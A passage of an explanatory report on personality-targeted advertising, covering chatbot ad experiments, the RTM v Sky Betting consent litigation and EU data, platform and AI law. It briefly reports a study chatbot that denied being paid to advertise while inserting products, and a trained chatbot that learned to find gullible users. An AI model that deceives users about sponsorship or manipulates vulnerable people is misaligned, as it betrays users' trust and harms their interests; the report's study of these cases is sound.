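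Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, write that many participants said their decisions had been influenced. The experiment did not measure purchases. It also had no group that saw advertisements chosen without a profile, so it can't show whether estimating personality made the advertisements more effective. The chatbot added a product whenever one was even remotely relevant, which probably made the advertising easier to notice than occasional placements would be.

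ChatGPT keeps labelled advertisements below its answers, so these results don't directly apply to its users, but they suggest that the separation is worth keeping. If a label makes users trust a company less, the company has a reason to make the label hard to see.

Roughly 18 participants in the study asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to remove them, many more than clicked on the label. One asked whether someone was paying it to advertise, and it answered no. Tang and colleagues recommend building controls into the conversation, so that users can ask why a product appears and turn the advertising off. This would work only if the chatbot had accurate information about its own advertising and answered truthfully.

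### Warnings about matched messages

A "Sponsored" label does not reveal that an advertisement was worded to suit the reader's personality. Carrella and colleagues tested a more specific warning. They recruited British people from the top and bottom 30% of openness scores and showed each 15 political advertisements, ten matched to their level of openness and five not. A pop-up covered five of the matched advertisements until the person closed it. In the last two studies, it said that the advertisement "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and that this probably resulted from psychological microtargeting.

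| Average persuasiveness rating, out of 5 | Not matched | Matched, with warning | Matched, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study (666 people) | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| Second study (432 people) | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| Third study (669 people) | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 |

Matched advertisements kept most of their advantage despite the warning in every study. On an unweighted average, matching raised ratings by 0.18 points and the warning lowered them by 0.04, leaving roughly three quarters of the advantage. The warning's effect was statistically significant only in the third study.

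Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warnings made no meaningful difference, which somewhat overstates their results. They treated any change smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, but the whole advantage of matching was only 0.15 to 0.21 points. A warning could therefore remove most of the advantage in the second study and still be counted as making no meaningful difference. The results do support the narrower claim in the paper's title, that a warning fails to eliminate the advantage.

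The experiment's design may have weakened the warning. Participants knew that their personality scores came from questionnaires they had agreed to fill in, so they had little reason to feel spied on. Simchon and colleagues cite evidence that advertisements are much less effective when people learn that an advertiser used information inferred without their consent. A warning such as "This company inferred from your chats that you avoid groups" might therefore affect Nora more. Some participants may also have read the warning as a recommendation, since they learned from it that the message suited them.

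Matz and colleagues had found something similar with their iPhone advertisements. They told one group that AI had written the advertisements, and another that it had also tailored them to different personalities. Neither statement significantly changed the effect of matching. But participants saw both versions side by side, so they were not being secretly targeted with one. With about 157 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest effect of disclosure.

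In the second study by Meguellati and colleagues, people who correctly identified the AI advertisement chose it 21.2 percentage points less often. Disclosing the use of AI may therefore put people off, but participants guessed which advertisement was AI-made only after choosing their favourite, so some may have guessed that AI made the one they already disliked. People also can't tell whether a message matches their personality just from knowing that AI wrote it.

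### Knowing one's own score

Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, tried to help people recognise matched messages for themselves. They showed the ten beauty advertisements from the 2017 campaign to British women aged 18 to 40, the same group the campaign had addressed, and asked them to judge whether each advertisement targeted their own personality type.

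Before the test, one group answered eight questions about extraversion. They then learned whether they were extraverted or introverted and how many people out of 100 were more so, and had to stay on the results page for a minute. A control group did the same for an unrelated trait, their interest in technology. The group with extraversion scores identified 90% of the advertisements correctly, compared with 64% for the control group. The final sample had 284 women.

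A second experiment with 544 women tested which part of the exercise mattered:

| What participants did before the test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Read a description of extraversion | 72% |
| Read the description and answered the questions, without a score | 83% |
| Read about the technology trait | 70% |
| Read about the technology trait and answered questions on it | 67% |

A description alone did not help, which suggests that the explanatory pages companies and regulators rely on may not protect users. Thinking about their own behaviour helped people even without a score, though the score in the first experiment helped more.

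The 90% figure overstates how well people would recognise targeted advertisements outside the experiment. Participants knew that the advertisements targeted personality and that they had to look for this. The researchers also classed everyone above the 50th percentile as an extravert and everyone below it as an introvert, and used the same split to score the answers. To be scored correct, a participant at the 52nd percentile had to say that "Love the spotlight" targeted her, just after the feedback had told her that she was an extravert. Part of the improvement therefore comes from participants learning the label used to score their answers.

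People can also recognise a matched message and still be persuaded by it. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues measured only recognition. In the warning studies, a pop-up identified matched messages for people, yet most of the effect remained. No participant in either set of experiments had to decide whether to buy something. One practical advantage of the exercise is that people can do it on an independent website without the advertising platform's cooperation. However, it covers only one trait, and an advertiser could switch to another.

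### Using matching to help people

The same technique can promote things that are good for the recipient. A savings app might send Nora the message "Set it up once, and it saves quietly in the background", and send her brother "Challenge your friends to save $100 this month". Matz and colleagues mention saving, healthy habits and support for the environment as possible uses and cite earlier research on each. They did not test messages about saving, but they did test messages encouraging exercise, matched to whether a person is more motivated by achieving good outcomes or preventing bad ones. The effect was small and not statistically significant.

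The donation experiments by Caffier and colleagues give stronger evidence that personalization can serve a good cause, because they involved actual payments. But they matched messages to demographic groups instead of personality traits, and the gain over general posts appeared in only one of two experiments. A message that raises more donations also helps the charity but not necessarily its reader, who gives up money that a saver would keep.

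An app needs consent even when its purpose is good. If a savings app infers Nora's personality from her private chats, it learns the same thing about her that a lender would, and it could later use that estimate to sell her a loan. The app could instead show her both messages when she signs up and ask which kind of reminder she prefers. She would then get wording that suits her without the app having to estimate her personality.

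## Gambling offers, behavioural profiles and the validity of consent

Matz and colleagues warned in 2017 that a company could show casino advertisements to people with traits linked to problem gambling. A betting company, Sky Betting and Gaming (SBG), sent offers to a problem gambler without estimating his personality. The gambler, whom the courts call RTM to keep him anonymous, sued SBG in England over its use of his data between 2017 and early 2019. He won in the High Court in January 2025 and lost in the Court of Appeal in April 2026, and the Supreme Court has since allowed part of a further appeal. No court has yet decided whether SBG's marketing caused his losses.

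### How SBG scored its customers

SBG scored behaviour and commercial value, not Big Five traits. According to Computer Weekly's *High Court*, it kept about 500 data points on each customer, updated them continuously, and received more data from outside companies. RTM's lawyer explained in Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* that SBG worked out some of the data points itself, such as a customer's favourite time of day for gambling and whether they were "high value". SBG's marketing team used models of how likely customers were to respond to offers, and fed the customers' responses into the next campaign.

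The Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026) found no evidence for the High Court's belief that SBG had used cookies (small files that let a website recognise a browser) to personalise its offers to RTM. SBG used cookie data for advertisements on social media and other websites, but built its customer profiles mainly from transactions. It could therefore have built a detailed profile of RTM from his betting even if he had refused every cookie.

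SBG also had a system for stopping marketing to customers at risk of harm. It never rated RTM's risk high enough to stop the marketing, although the marketing models had classified him as a high-value customer. The High Court judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, found that he could not realistically have reached the financial triggers, even when he was spending all the money he could get.

Three invented customers show how this can happen. Suppose a company ranks customers by what it expects each offer to bring in:

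expected deposit = chance of a deposit × usual deposit

It stops marketing to anyone who loses more than £2,000 a month.

| Customer | Chance of a deposit after an offer | Usual deposit | Expected deposit | Monthly loss | Monthly income | Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional gambler | 2% | £20 | £0.40 | £10 | £2,500 | Continues |
| Wealthy gambler | 5% | £200 | £10.00 | £2,500 | £20,000 | Stops |
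| Compulsive gambler | 25% | £50 | £12.50 | £1,200 | £1,600 | Continues |

The compulsive gambler, who loses three quarters of his income, ranks first, while the safeguard protects the wealthy gambler, who loses an eighth of his income. The company can reach addicts without anyone there intending it, and its records don't describe anyone as addicted. SBG's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive high-value customers might also be those most at risk of harm.

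The case matters for targeting by personality because a model that predicts who will respond to an offer can find the people least able to resist it, whether its inputs are bets, Likes or an inferred neuroticism score. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained found its gullible users in much the same way. Removing personality scores from such a system would therefore not solve the problem.

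### The offers and the losses

When RTM activated his account in April 2017, he clicked "accept and close" on a cookie notice. He received no direct marketing at first. SBG's records indicate that he opted in on 26 July, and its offers began two days later. They continued until around the end of 2018. SBG then suspended his account for safer-gambling reasons, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1428*. UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) reports that he received about two marketing emails a day on average, and The Guardian's *UK betting giants under fire for ads targeting at-risk gamblers* (2025) reports a total of more than 1,300 over two years.

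RTM lost over £45,000 with SBG in almost ten years, according to Focus Gaming News' *Flutter's Sky Betting & Gaming loses court case on customer data*. Most of those years fall outside the period he sued over, so the figure does not measure what the marketing cost him. The Christian Institute, a campaigning organisation, describes him in *Gambling giant unlawfully bombarded suicidal gambler with ads* as heavily in debt and suicidal when SBG selected him as a high-value customer.

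He argues that the offers made him gamble more, lose more and suffer distress. To assess this, a court would have to estimate what he would have lost without the offers. It could compare his betting before and after 28 July 2017, but the earlier period lasted only about three months. He may also have opted in because he was already gambling more, in which case his losses would have risen without any emails.

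The claimant told the High Court that he was astounded to learn how SBG had used his behaviour to market to him, and the judge believed him. SBG had argued that he must have noticed how closely the offers were tailored. He learned about the profiling by requesting his data, and received much more of that data only through the lawsuit.

### The High Court's three questions

British rules required SBG to have consent for cookies and marketing emails, and SBG relied mainly on consent for profiling too. Collins Rice divided the question of whether RTM had consented into three parts.

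She first considered what RTM had understood. He had clicked the buttons without reading the notices or thinking about them, so he had little or no idea that SBG was using his behaviour to tailor its marketing. She found that he "lacked subjective consent".

That did not settle the case, because the law can respect someone's free choice not to read a notice if they could easily have found out what the company would do with their data. The second question was therefore whether RTM had chosen freely. Collins Rice accepted that RTM's gambling problem had impaired his decisions throughout the period. He had the legal capacity to consent, but treated the requests for consent as obstacles to placing his next bet.

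Her third question was whether SBG could prove valid consent. A pre-ticked box is weak evidence of consent, since a customer may never notice it. In spring 2018, SBG introduced a much more careful process that required customers to scroll through the terms and the privacy notice and tick two boxes after each. SBG's records show that RTM ticked all four and then chose to "continue with my current preferences" on marketing. The judge thought that this process made a free choice probable for customers in general, but she gave more weight to specific evidence that RTM's choice was not free.

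She concluded that his consent was not good enough, although she wrote that the balance might be a fine one, and she confined the ruling to his case and the period in question. She also held that the profiling could not be lawful if the marketing was not, because it had no purpose apart from the marketing. The ruling uses the word "parasitic" to describe this legal dependence. Computer Weekly and Decision Marketing both put the word in their headlines, where it sounds like a moral judgement on SBG.

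### SBG's defence and the appeal

SBG argued that customers had always been able to choose whether to receive marketing, and that RTM had chosen to receive it. It also claimed a legitimate interest in profiling, which would make consent to the profiling unnecessary. However, it has accepted that how it obtained consent to cookies before the 2018 changes was inadequate.

On appeal, SBG objected that no company could meet the High Court's standard, because some customer might have a hidden condition that made their consent invalid, however clear the company's notices were. The Court of Appeal agreed, and said that sellers of alcohol would face the same risk, as would a company whose customer ticked a box because a blackmailer had ordered them to.

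The court replaced the three questions with an objective test. A company must show that the customer signalled agreement, such as by ticking a box, and that this signal was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Judges assess all four conditions from what the company and the customer communicated to each other and from their general relationship. The customer's thoughts and any addiction are irrelevant. Lord Justice Warby, who wrote the judgment, pointed out that the legislation defines consent as an "indication" of a person's wishes, which is an outward act. He also thought that the High Court had treated consent as a matter of degree without making clear how to measure it or how much was enough.

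The appeal judges also found the trial unfair to SBG. RTM had argued that he never opted in to marketing and that SBG had not obtained valid consent, but not that addiction made his consent invalid. The trial judge had developed that analysis herself, and SBG had little chance to answer it.

The objection that businesses can't know a customer's state of mind is strong for blackmail, which leaves no trace in a company's records, but weaker for a gambling problem when the company records every bet and predicts what each customer will do next. SBG and the Information Commissioner, who heads the ICO and intervened in the appeal, partly accepted this and suggested that a gambling problem should count against consent if the company knew or ought to have known about it. The Court of Appeal rejected this compromise because it would require courts to investigate the state of mind of both the customer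 and the company. A company might then have to prove that a customer's judgement was not impaired, or that it had no reason to know it was.

Warby suggested two other ways to protect vulnerable customers. If a customer tells a company about a condition that casts doubt on their ability to choose, ticking a box might no longer be unambiguous consent. It might also be unfair to process someone's data when the company knows, or should know, that they cannot choose freely. Fairness seems a better basis for protection than consent, because a company has to treat people's data fairly even if they have consented. But the fairness argument is untested in this case, where RTM's complaints of unfairness concern SBG's privacy notices, not his addiction.

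A duty to notice vulnerability would also reduce customers' privacy, since the company would have to infer who has a gambling problem. RTM argues that SBG's data already revealed his gambling problem and therefore counted as special-category data. A company could also use an estimate made to stop offers to decide who should receive them, so customers would need a guarantee that it used the estimate only to protect them.

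Lopez (2026), a partner at the law firm that represented SBG, describes the ruling in *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers* as setting the standard for consent to direct marketing. That standard may not last, because the UK Supreme Court granted permission to appeal "in part" on 28 September (*Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)*, 2026). The court's case page lists three issues, including whether consent has a subjective element, but does not specify which of them the permission covers. RTM's remaining claims, including those about fairness, are also undecided.

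Under the objective test, Nora would be bound if she clicked "accept" on a clear request to infer her personality for advertising, even if she had not read it. But her click on a vague request to "improve the service" would still not cover personality-based advertising.

### How common the harm is

In September 2024, the ICO reprimanded SBG for using cookies to share customers' data with advertising companies without consent over seven weeks in early 2023. Computer Weekly reports that the ICO found no evidence that SBG deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers. This does not rule out that SBG's models reached them unintentionally. The reprimand also did not establish that anyone lost money.

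Advisers to the Gambling Commission, the British regulator, wrote that operators were using the data and analytic tools of companies such as Google and Facebook to find potential gamblers, some of whom would be vulnerable. In *Digital Profiling in the Online Gambling Industry*, Christl (2022) traced data flows between SBG and companies including Google, Facebook and the credit agency TransUnion. The investigation, commissioned by a campaign group, documents profiling but not its effect on gamblers' losses.

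There is less evidence on the amount of harm. Binde (2014) considered it very difficult, if not impossible, to assess how many people gamble excessively because of advertising, but thought the effect was probably relatively small in general. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Impacts of Advertising on Gambling Behavior in Massachusetts* (2024) still reported relatively few studies of how gambling advertising might increase harm, compared with abundant research on alcohol and tobacco. Binde wrote before much of today's targeting existed, and his estimate covers advertising as a whole, not daily emails to people who already gamble heavily.

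A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose targeted offers make 1% of customers lose an extra £2,000 a year and have no effect on the rest. The average loss rises by only 0.01 × £2,000 = £20. If annual losses have a standard deviation of £1,000, a study would need roughly 40,000 customers with offers and 40,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few outside researchers could run a study that large, but a large betting company could do it by withholding its offers from a random group of customers. It could also look separately at customers who show signs of a gambling problem, among whom the effect should be easier to detect.

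None of this evidence measures harm from personality inference. SBG had no personality scores, and the experiments on trait-matched messages did not record debts or addiction. To isolate the effect of a personality score, researchers would have to compare customers' losses when a company used the score with their losses when it used betting records alone. The score might add little for existing customers, because their past bets are more direct evidence of how they gamble. It could matter more for people who have never placed a bet, because a betting company has no records of their gambling.

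## European Union law on inferred traits and manipulation

Britain took the consent rules in RTM's case from European Union law and kept them after leaving the EU. Within the EU, these rules apply alongside laws on online platforms, artificial intelligence and consumer protection. These laws restrict companies from inferring personality for advertising, but none bans it. The restrictions depend on which data the company uses, where the advertisement appears and how much harm it is likely to do.

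Suppose Nora lives in Vienna and uses a free chatbot. The provider estimates her extraversion at 2.3 out of 5 from her messages about a party and a holiday, and stores the score with her account. A cabin company pays the provider to show its "No small talk" advertisement to people with low scores, and Nora sees it below an answer about long weekends.

### Whether the score counts as profiling

Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), personal data include opinions and assessments. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held this in a 2017 case about an examiner's comments on an exam paper. Nora's score is therefore personal data, even though she never supplied it and it may be wrong.

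The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. Its examples include preferences, interests, reliability and behaviour. The list is open, and an extraversion score fits the definition even though personality is not listed. Profiling does not require the provider to store a score. A system that generates a search query such as "holiday for someone who avoids groups" has already evaluated Nora, even if it discards the query a second later.

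Profiling is lawful if the company has one of the legal bases in the GDPR and follows the regulation's general principles. One principle, purpose limitation, restricts the reuse of data for new purposes. So if the provider also wants to use Nora's message about the party for advertising, it must tell her and have a legal basis for doing so.

### Consent or legitimate interest

The leading judgment on that basis is *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), which the Court of Justice of the EU issued in July 2023. Germany's competition authority had objected to how Facebook combined people's accounts with data about what they did on other websites and apps. Lewis Silkin's *The end of consent-less tracking by online platforms in the EU?* explains that users had agreed to this only by accepting the general terms when they signed up.

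Meta first argued that it needed the data to fulfil its contract with users. The court held that a company can rely on a contract only if the processing is objectively indispensable to the service, and doubted that personalized content met this test. A chatbot can answer a question without knowing that the user is an introvert, so its provider probably could not rely on a contract to justify inferring that trait.

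The second possible basis is legitimate interest. The company must show that it has a lawful interest, that it needs the data to pursue it, and that the person's interests do not outweigh its own. This comparison takes account of what people can reasonably expect. The GDPR names direct marketing as a possible legitimate interest, but the court held that Facebook's users could not reasonably expect such extensive processing for personalized advertising without their consent, even though the service was free. Computer Weekly reports that Meta had switched to legitimate interest after European regulators rejected its contract argument in January 2023.

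The judgment leaves open the possibility that some targeted advertisements can rely on legitimate interest. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 3 Personalized Advertising and Pricing* describes consent as the typical basis, but legitimate interest as possible depending on the context and safeguards. Nora's provider could argue that it used a few messages on its own service, whereas Facebook followed people across the internet. But people confide in chatbots and may not expect a holiday question to produce a personality score. The 18 ChatGPT users in the study by Monteiro and colleagues were least comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them, which supports requiring consent for such a score. Legitimate interest is more convincing for an advertisement based only on the topic of the current question.

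If the provider relies on consent, its request must specifically mention personality-based advertising. In the Meta case, the court held that users must be free to refuse unnecessary processing without giving up the whole service. A company may offer users who refuse an equivalent alternative without that processing, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

It is still open to dispute how high the fee can be and how similar the alternative must be. In 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, advised that large platforms will usually not get valid consent if users' only alternative is to pay. It recommended that platforms consider offering a free version without behavioural advertising. A chatbot provider could let free users avoid advertisements by accepting fewer messages, as OpenAI does, but a regulator might not consider the limited version equivalent.

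### When introversion reveals something more sensitive

The GDPR prohibits processing special-category data, such as health data, unless an exception applies. For advertising, the only realistic exception is explicit consent. Personality is not a special category, so it matters whether a personality score can reveal information that belongs to one.

In 2022, the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted the list of special categories broadly in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, case C-184/20. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and one director refused. The parts of the declarations that the authorities published online could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation. The court held that such data have special-category protection. Pinsent Masons,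 a law firm, explains that data qualify if somebody can work out the sensitive fact by comparison or deduction, and Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* quotes the court's phrase "liable indirectly to reveal".

A spouse's name reveals sexual orientation with near certainty, whereas introversion is only weakly related to most protected attributes. Suppose 210 of 3,000 users (7%) have social anxiety disorder, and 126 of them are among the 1,000 users with the lowest extraversion scores:

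- among all users: 210 / 3,000 = 7%
- among users with low scores: 126 / 1,000 = 12.6%

The low score nearly doubles the probability of the disorder, but 87% of people with such a score do not have it. If that were enough to make the score health data, many ordinary facts, such as a taste for solo hiking, would be health data too. The court has not set a minimum probability. In October 2024, in a case about the German pharmacy Lindenapotheke, it held that an online order for pharmacy medicines contains health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take them. Unlike a personality score, however, an order for medicine concerns health directly.

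Under the Meta judgment, the ban applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A provider therefore could not avoid the ban by arguing that its model is often wrong about anxiety, or that it only wanted to sell cabins.

A low extraversion score used to sell cabins is best read as ordinary personal data. That changes if the provider uses the score to find customers for an anxiety treatment, because introversion then serves as a proxy for a health condition. It may also change if the provider combines the score with high neuroticism and late-night messages about not coping, since together these reveal much more about a person's health than introversion does.

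The messages the provider uses to compute the score may be a bigger problem. If Nora has written about panic attacks, those messages are health data even if the score is not. In the Meta case, the court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the ban covers the whole set. A provider that processes people's entire chat histories to estimate extraversion would have to filter out such messages first or obtain explicit consent. Dash and colleagues found health details in stored memories, which suggests that perfect filtering is difficult.

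### How much data, and for how long

Even valid consent does not allow a company to use everything it knows about a person. In October 2024, the Court of Justice decided case C-446/21, which the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems had brought against Meta. Schrems had not stated his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile, but Meta's system analysed his interests and showed him advertisements aimed at gay people. He had mentioned his orientation at a public panel discussion, and one question was whether this allowed Meta to use other data about his orientation.

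The court held that a person who makes one fact public does not thereby allow a platform to collect related data elsewhere and analyse them for advertising. If Nora wrote on a public blog that she has social anxiety, her chatbot's provider could not treat the post as permission to search her private chats for further signs of it.

The other part of the ruling concerns data minimisation, the principle that a company may use only the data it needs for its purpose. The court ruled that a platform may not target advertising using all the personal data it has obtained, "without restriction as to time" and without distinguishing between types of data. A chatbot company therefore may not keep every conversation indefinitely and use them all to choose offers. The court did not set a maximum period, so regulators and national courts have to decide whether, for example, it is still proportionate to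 use a two-year-old message about a party to target a cabin advertisement.

### Seeing the score and objecting to its use

If Nora requests a copy of her data, the copy should include her score, because the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on access cover data a company has inferred. A separate right to move data to another service covers only data she provided, so it applies to her messages but not the score.

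The right of access, like the right to delete a memory, is less useful if the provider stores no separate trait score. The numbers a recommender holds for a user's account are probably personal data too, but the user would learn nothing from them unless the provider explained them.

The GDPR gives people more information about some automated decisions, including how the system reached them. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that this applies only if a decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. Choosing which cabin advertisement to show someone normally does neither. However, the regulators' guidelines on profiling treat some advertising that exploits vulnerability as having a similarly significant effect, such as repeatedly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty.

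She can object to direct marketing at any time without giving a reason. The provider must then stop using her data for it, including for related profiling, and cannot argue that its own interests outweigh hers. If the provider relied on her consent, she can also withdraw it, and doing so must be as easy as giving it. But the provider could still try to justify using the score for another purpose, such as giving her shorter answers. The right to object also protects her only if she knows that profiling may be taking place.

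### Whether the Digital Services Act covers chatbots

The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 prohibits online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling with special-category data. Unlike the GDPR, it makes no exception for explicit consent. Platforms also may not use profiling to choose advertisements for users they know with reasonable certainty are minors. Advertisements based only on the current page remain legal in both cases.

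The first ban does not cover an extraversion score that reveals nothing sensitive, so a platform may use such a score to target adults if it complies with the GDPR. The platform must also let users see who paid for an advertisement and the main parameters used to decide who would see it. If a platform selected Nora because of her low extraversion score, "You are interested in camping" would not be an adequate explanation. This duty concerns how the platform chose the recipient but does not expressly mention how it chose the wording. If Nora and her brother see different versions of the cabin advertisement, the platform might disclose only that it targeted people in Vienna. A regulator could argue that each version is a separate advertisement with its own recipients.

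These duties may not apply to Nora's chatbot at all. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public. Facebook does this with posts, but a chatbot's answer normally reaches only the person who asked. The position may differ from one part of a service to another:

| Where the offer appears | Do the DSA's advertising bans apply? | Reason |
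|---|---|---|
| In a social network's feed, chosen from chats with the network's assistant | Yes | The network disseminates users' posts to the public |
| Below a private chatbot answer | Probably not | The answer reaches one user |
| Beside answers from a chatbot's web search | Probably not | The bans name online platforms, not search engines |
| On a page where users publish chats or their own chatbots | Possibly, for that page | That part may count as a platform |

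OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU for the six months to September 2025. The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated. A designated search engine has to assess risks to society and keep a public archive of its advertisements, but it would not be subject to the two bans on profiling, which cover only online platforms. Two companies that use the same private chats to choose an advertisement could therefore face different rules only because one displays it in a public feed and the other below an answer.

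The definition depends on dissemination to the public, not on how intimate the data are, which weighs against extending it to chatbots' private answers. A broader reading would also bring in duties that make little sense for those answers, such as procedures for reporting other users' illegal posts. The argument for it is that chatbots increasingly combine search, shopping and published content, and that a narrow reading leaves out a service to which people may confide more than they post on Facebook.

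The Digital Markets Act, a separate law for the largest technology companies, also limits how these "gatekeepers" use personal data for targeted advertising without consent, according to Inside Privacy. Meta is a gatekeeper, so the law applies to its social networks whatever the status of its assistant under the DSA.

### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned certain uses of AI wherever they occur, including in private chats. Two of the bans could apply to trait-matched offers, and companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

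The first concerns AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Several further conditions must also be met before the ban applies. The technique must aim at or result in a material distortion of someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The conditions give very different results for Nora's cabin and for an invented casino whose system sends offers to compulsive gamblers at the hours when they are least able to resist:

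| Condition | Quiet-cabin advertisement | Casino offers |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably not, since the line is true | Probably, since the timing exploits a loss of control |
| Impaired ability to decide | No, Nora can weigh price and place | Likely |
| Decision the person would not otherwise make | Possibly | Likely, but hard to prove for one person |
| Significant harm | No, at worst a dull weekend | Likely, through debt and distress |

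The second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It does not require a manipulative technique, but it has the same threshold of significant harm. It does not list introversion or neuroticism. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also exclude loneliness, because anybody can experience it and it isn't a specific social or economic situation. Exploiting loneliness may still fall under the first ban. Sending the message "Everyone else has plans this weekend" to people whom a model rates as lonely would therefore be banned only if it met all the conditions in the table.

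Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on its severity, duration and reversibility, the number of people affected and how vulnerable they are. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and small harms can add up to a significant one. One unwanted cabin booking would not be significant, but a long series of purchases that left someone unable to pay the rent could be.

People who think the Act bans some ordinary trait-matched advertising can cite its wording and the experiments. The ban covers a system's effects as well as its aims, and the guidelines give the example of highly persuasive messages that are tailored with a person's data and lead to significant harm. Participants in the study by Peters and colleagues did not know that a chatbot was rating their personality, and most of the advantage of matched wording remained despite the warnings that Carrella and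 colleagues tested. Under the guidelines, a system can also break the rule by learning manipulative techniques in training, for example from human feedback, even if its makers did not intend this. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained shows how this could happen.

The Act's preamble states that "common and legitimate commercial practices", such as advertising that complies with the law, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from persuasion, and treat personalization based on people's preferences as acceptable unless it undermines their autonomy or exploits their vulnerabilities in harmful ways. The measured effects of matching messages to personality are small, and none of the experiments found that it impaired people's ability to decide.

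The second view is stronger for most products. Matching an advertisement to someone's personality rarely meets the AI Act's conditions on harm and impaired judgement by itself, so the cabin advertisement is almost certainly legal under the Act. But the exception for advertising depends on compliance with other laws. The product and the recipient also matter more than whether the company used a Big Five score, so using a model to sell ruinous loans to anxious people could be unlawful even if using it to sell them crosswords is lawful.

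### Where the AI Act names personality

The Act does mention personality elsewhere, in its ban on social scoring, which means classifying people over time by their behaviour or by "known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics". The ban applies if the score leads to worse treatment in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data arose, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the person's behaviour. Showing Nora a different slogan would hardly count as worse treatment, but the ban could apply if a lender charged her more because she had been classified as unsociable from her private chats.

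The Act also forbids predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or an assessment of their personality traits. Some other police assessments of personality are legal but count as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Systems that allocate tasks to workers based on personal traits also count as high-risk.

The AI Act classifies AI systems that target job advertisements as high-risk, but not those that target ordinary product advertising. If Nora's provider used her score to decide whether to show her an advertisement for a sales job, it would face much stricter rules than it does for the cabin. The distinction is sensible, because someone who never sees a job advertisement may miss a chance of work, which usually matters much more than missing an offer for a cabin.

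### Consumer law and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

Existing consumer law has a lower threshold than the AI Act. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional standards and is likely to lead consumers to a purchase they would not otherwise make, even if it causes no significant harm. If a company aims a practice at a particular group, authorities assess it from the viewpoint of that group's average member. In guidance from 2021, the Commission added that they may take the viewpoint of a single person if the practice is highly personalized. An authority could therefore ask how Nora's advertisement affects an average introvert, or Nora herself. A true line about a quiet cabin would probably pass, but pressure based on a known fear might not.

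On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every EU country. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists online profiling among the practices it addresses, especially where companies exploit consumers' vulnerabilities for profit. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 12 would extend the DSA's two bans on advertising based on profiling to traders outside online platforms. This would close much of the gap for chatbots. A provider could no longer use data about Nora's health to show her targeted ads below a private answer, even with her explicit consent.

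The extension would not protect Nora from the use of an ordinary introversion score. Article 12 covers minors and special-category data, and Nora is an adult whose score is probably neither health data nor any other special category. According to the blog, the option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment included a broader ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 omits this ban. Other provisions may prohibit some of the same practices. Article 10 would forbid traders to design online interfaces in a way that is likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers". A chatbot's conversation is arguably part of its interface, so the rule might apply to an assistant that plays on a user's fear to steer them towards a purchase.

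Article 13 would ban personalized pricing that is reasonably likely to cause harm, but only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. It would probably not help Nora if the cabin company charged introverts €10 more because they value quiet. Traders would not have to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. This spares customers further profiling, but may also let a company escape the ban by avoiding finding out.

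In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the proposal leaves people too much responsibility for protecting themselves. She points out that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can make anybody vulnerable for a time, and that companies infer such weaknesses from behaviour. The proposal would recognise a "specific misfortune or circumstance" only if it is serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A bereavement might qualify, but a lonely evening probably would not, even though an advertiser could use either.

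A broader test would also make it hard for traders to tell which moods made an offer unlawful, and it would raise the same privacy problem as a duty to detect gambling addiction. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal gives enough protection in cases involving AI agents and personalized prices.

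Under the proposal, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some infringements across several countries. But the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions on it, and its rules would not apply until 12 months after it enters into force.

### The Digital Omnibus and the definition of personal data

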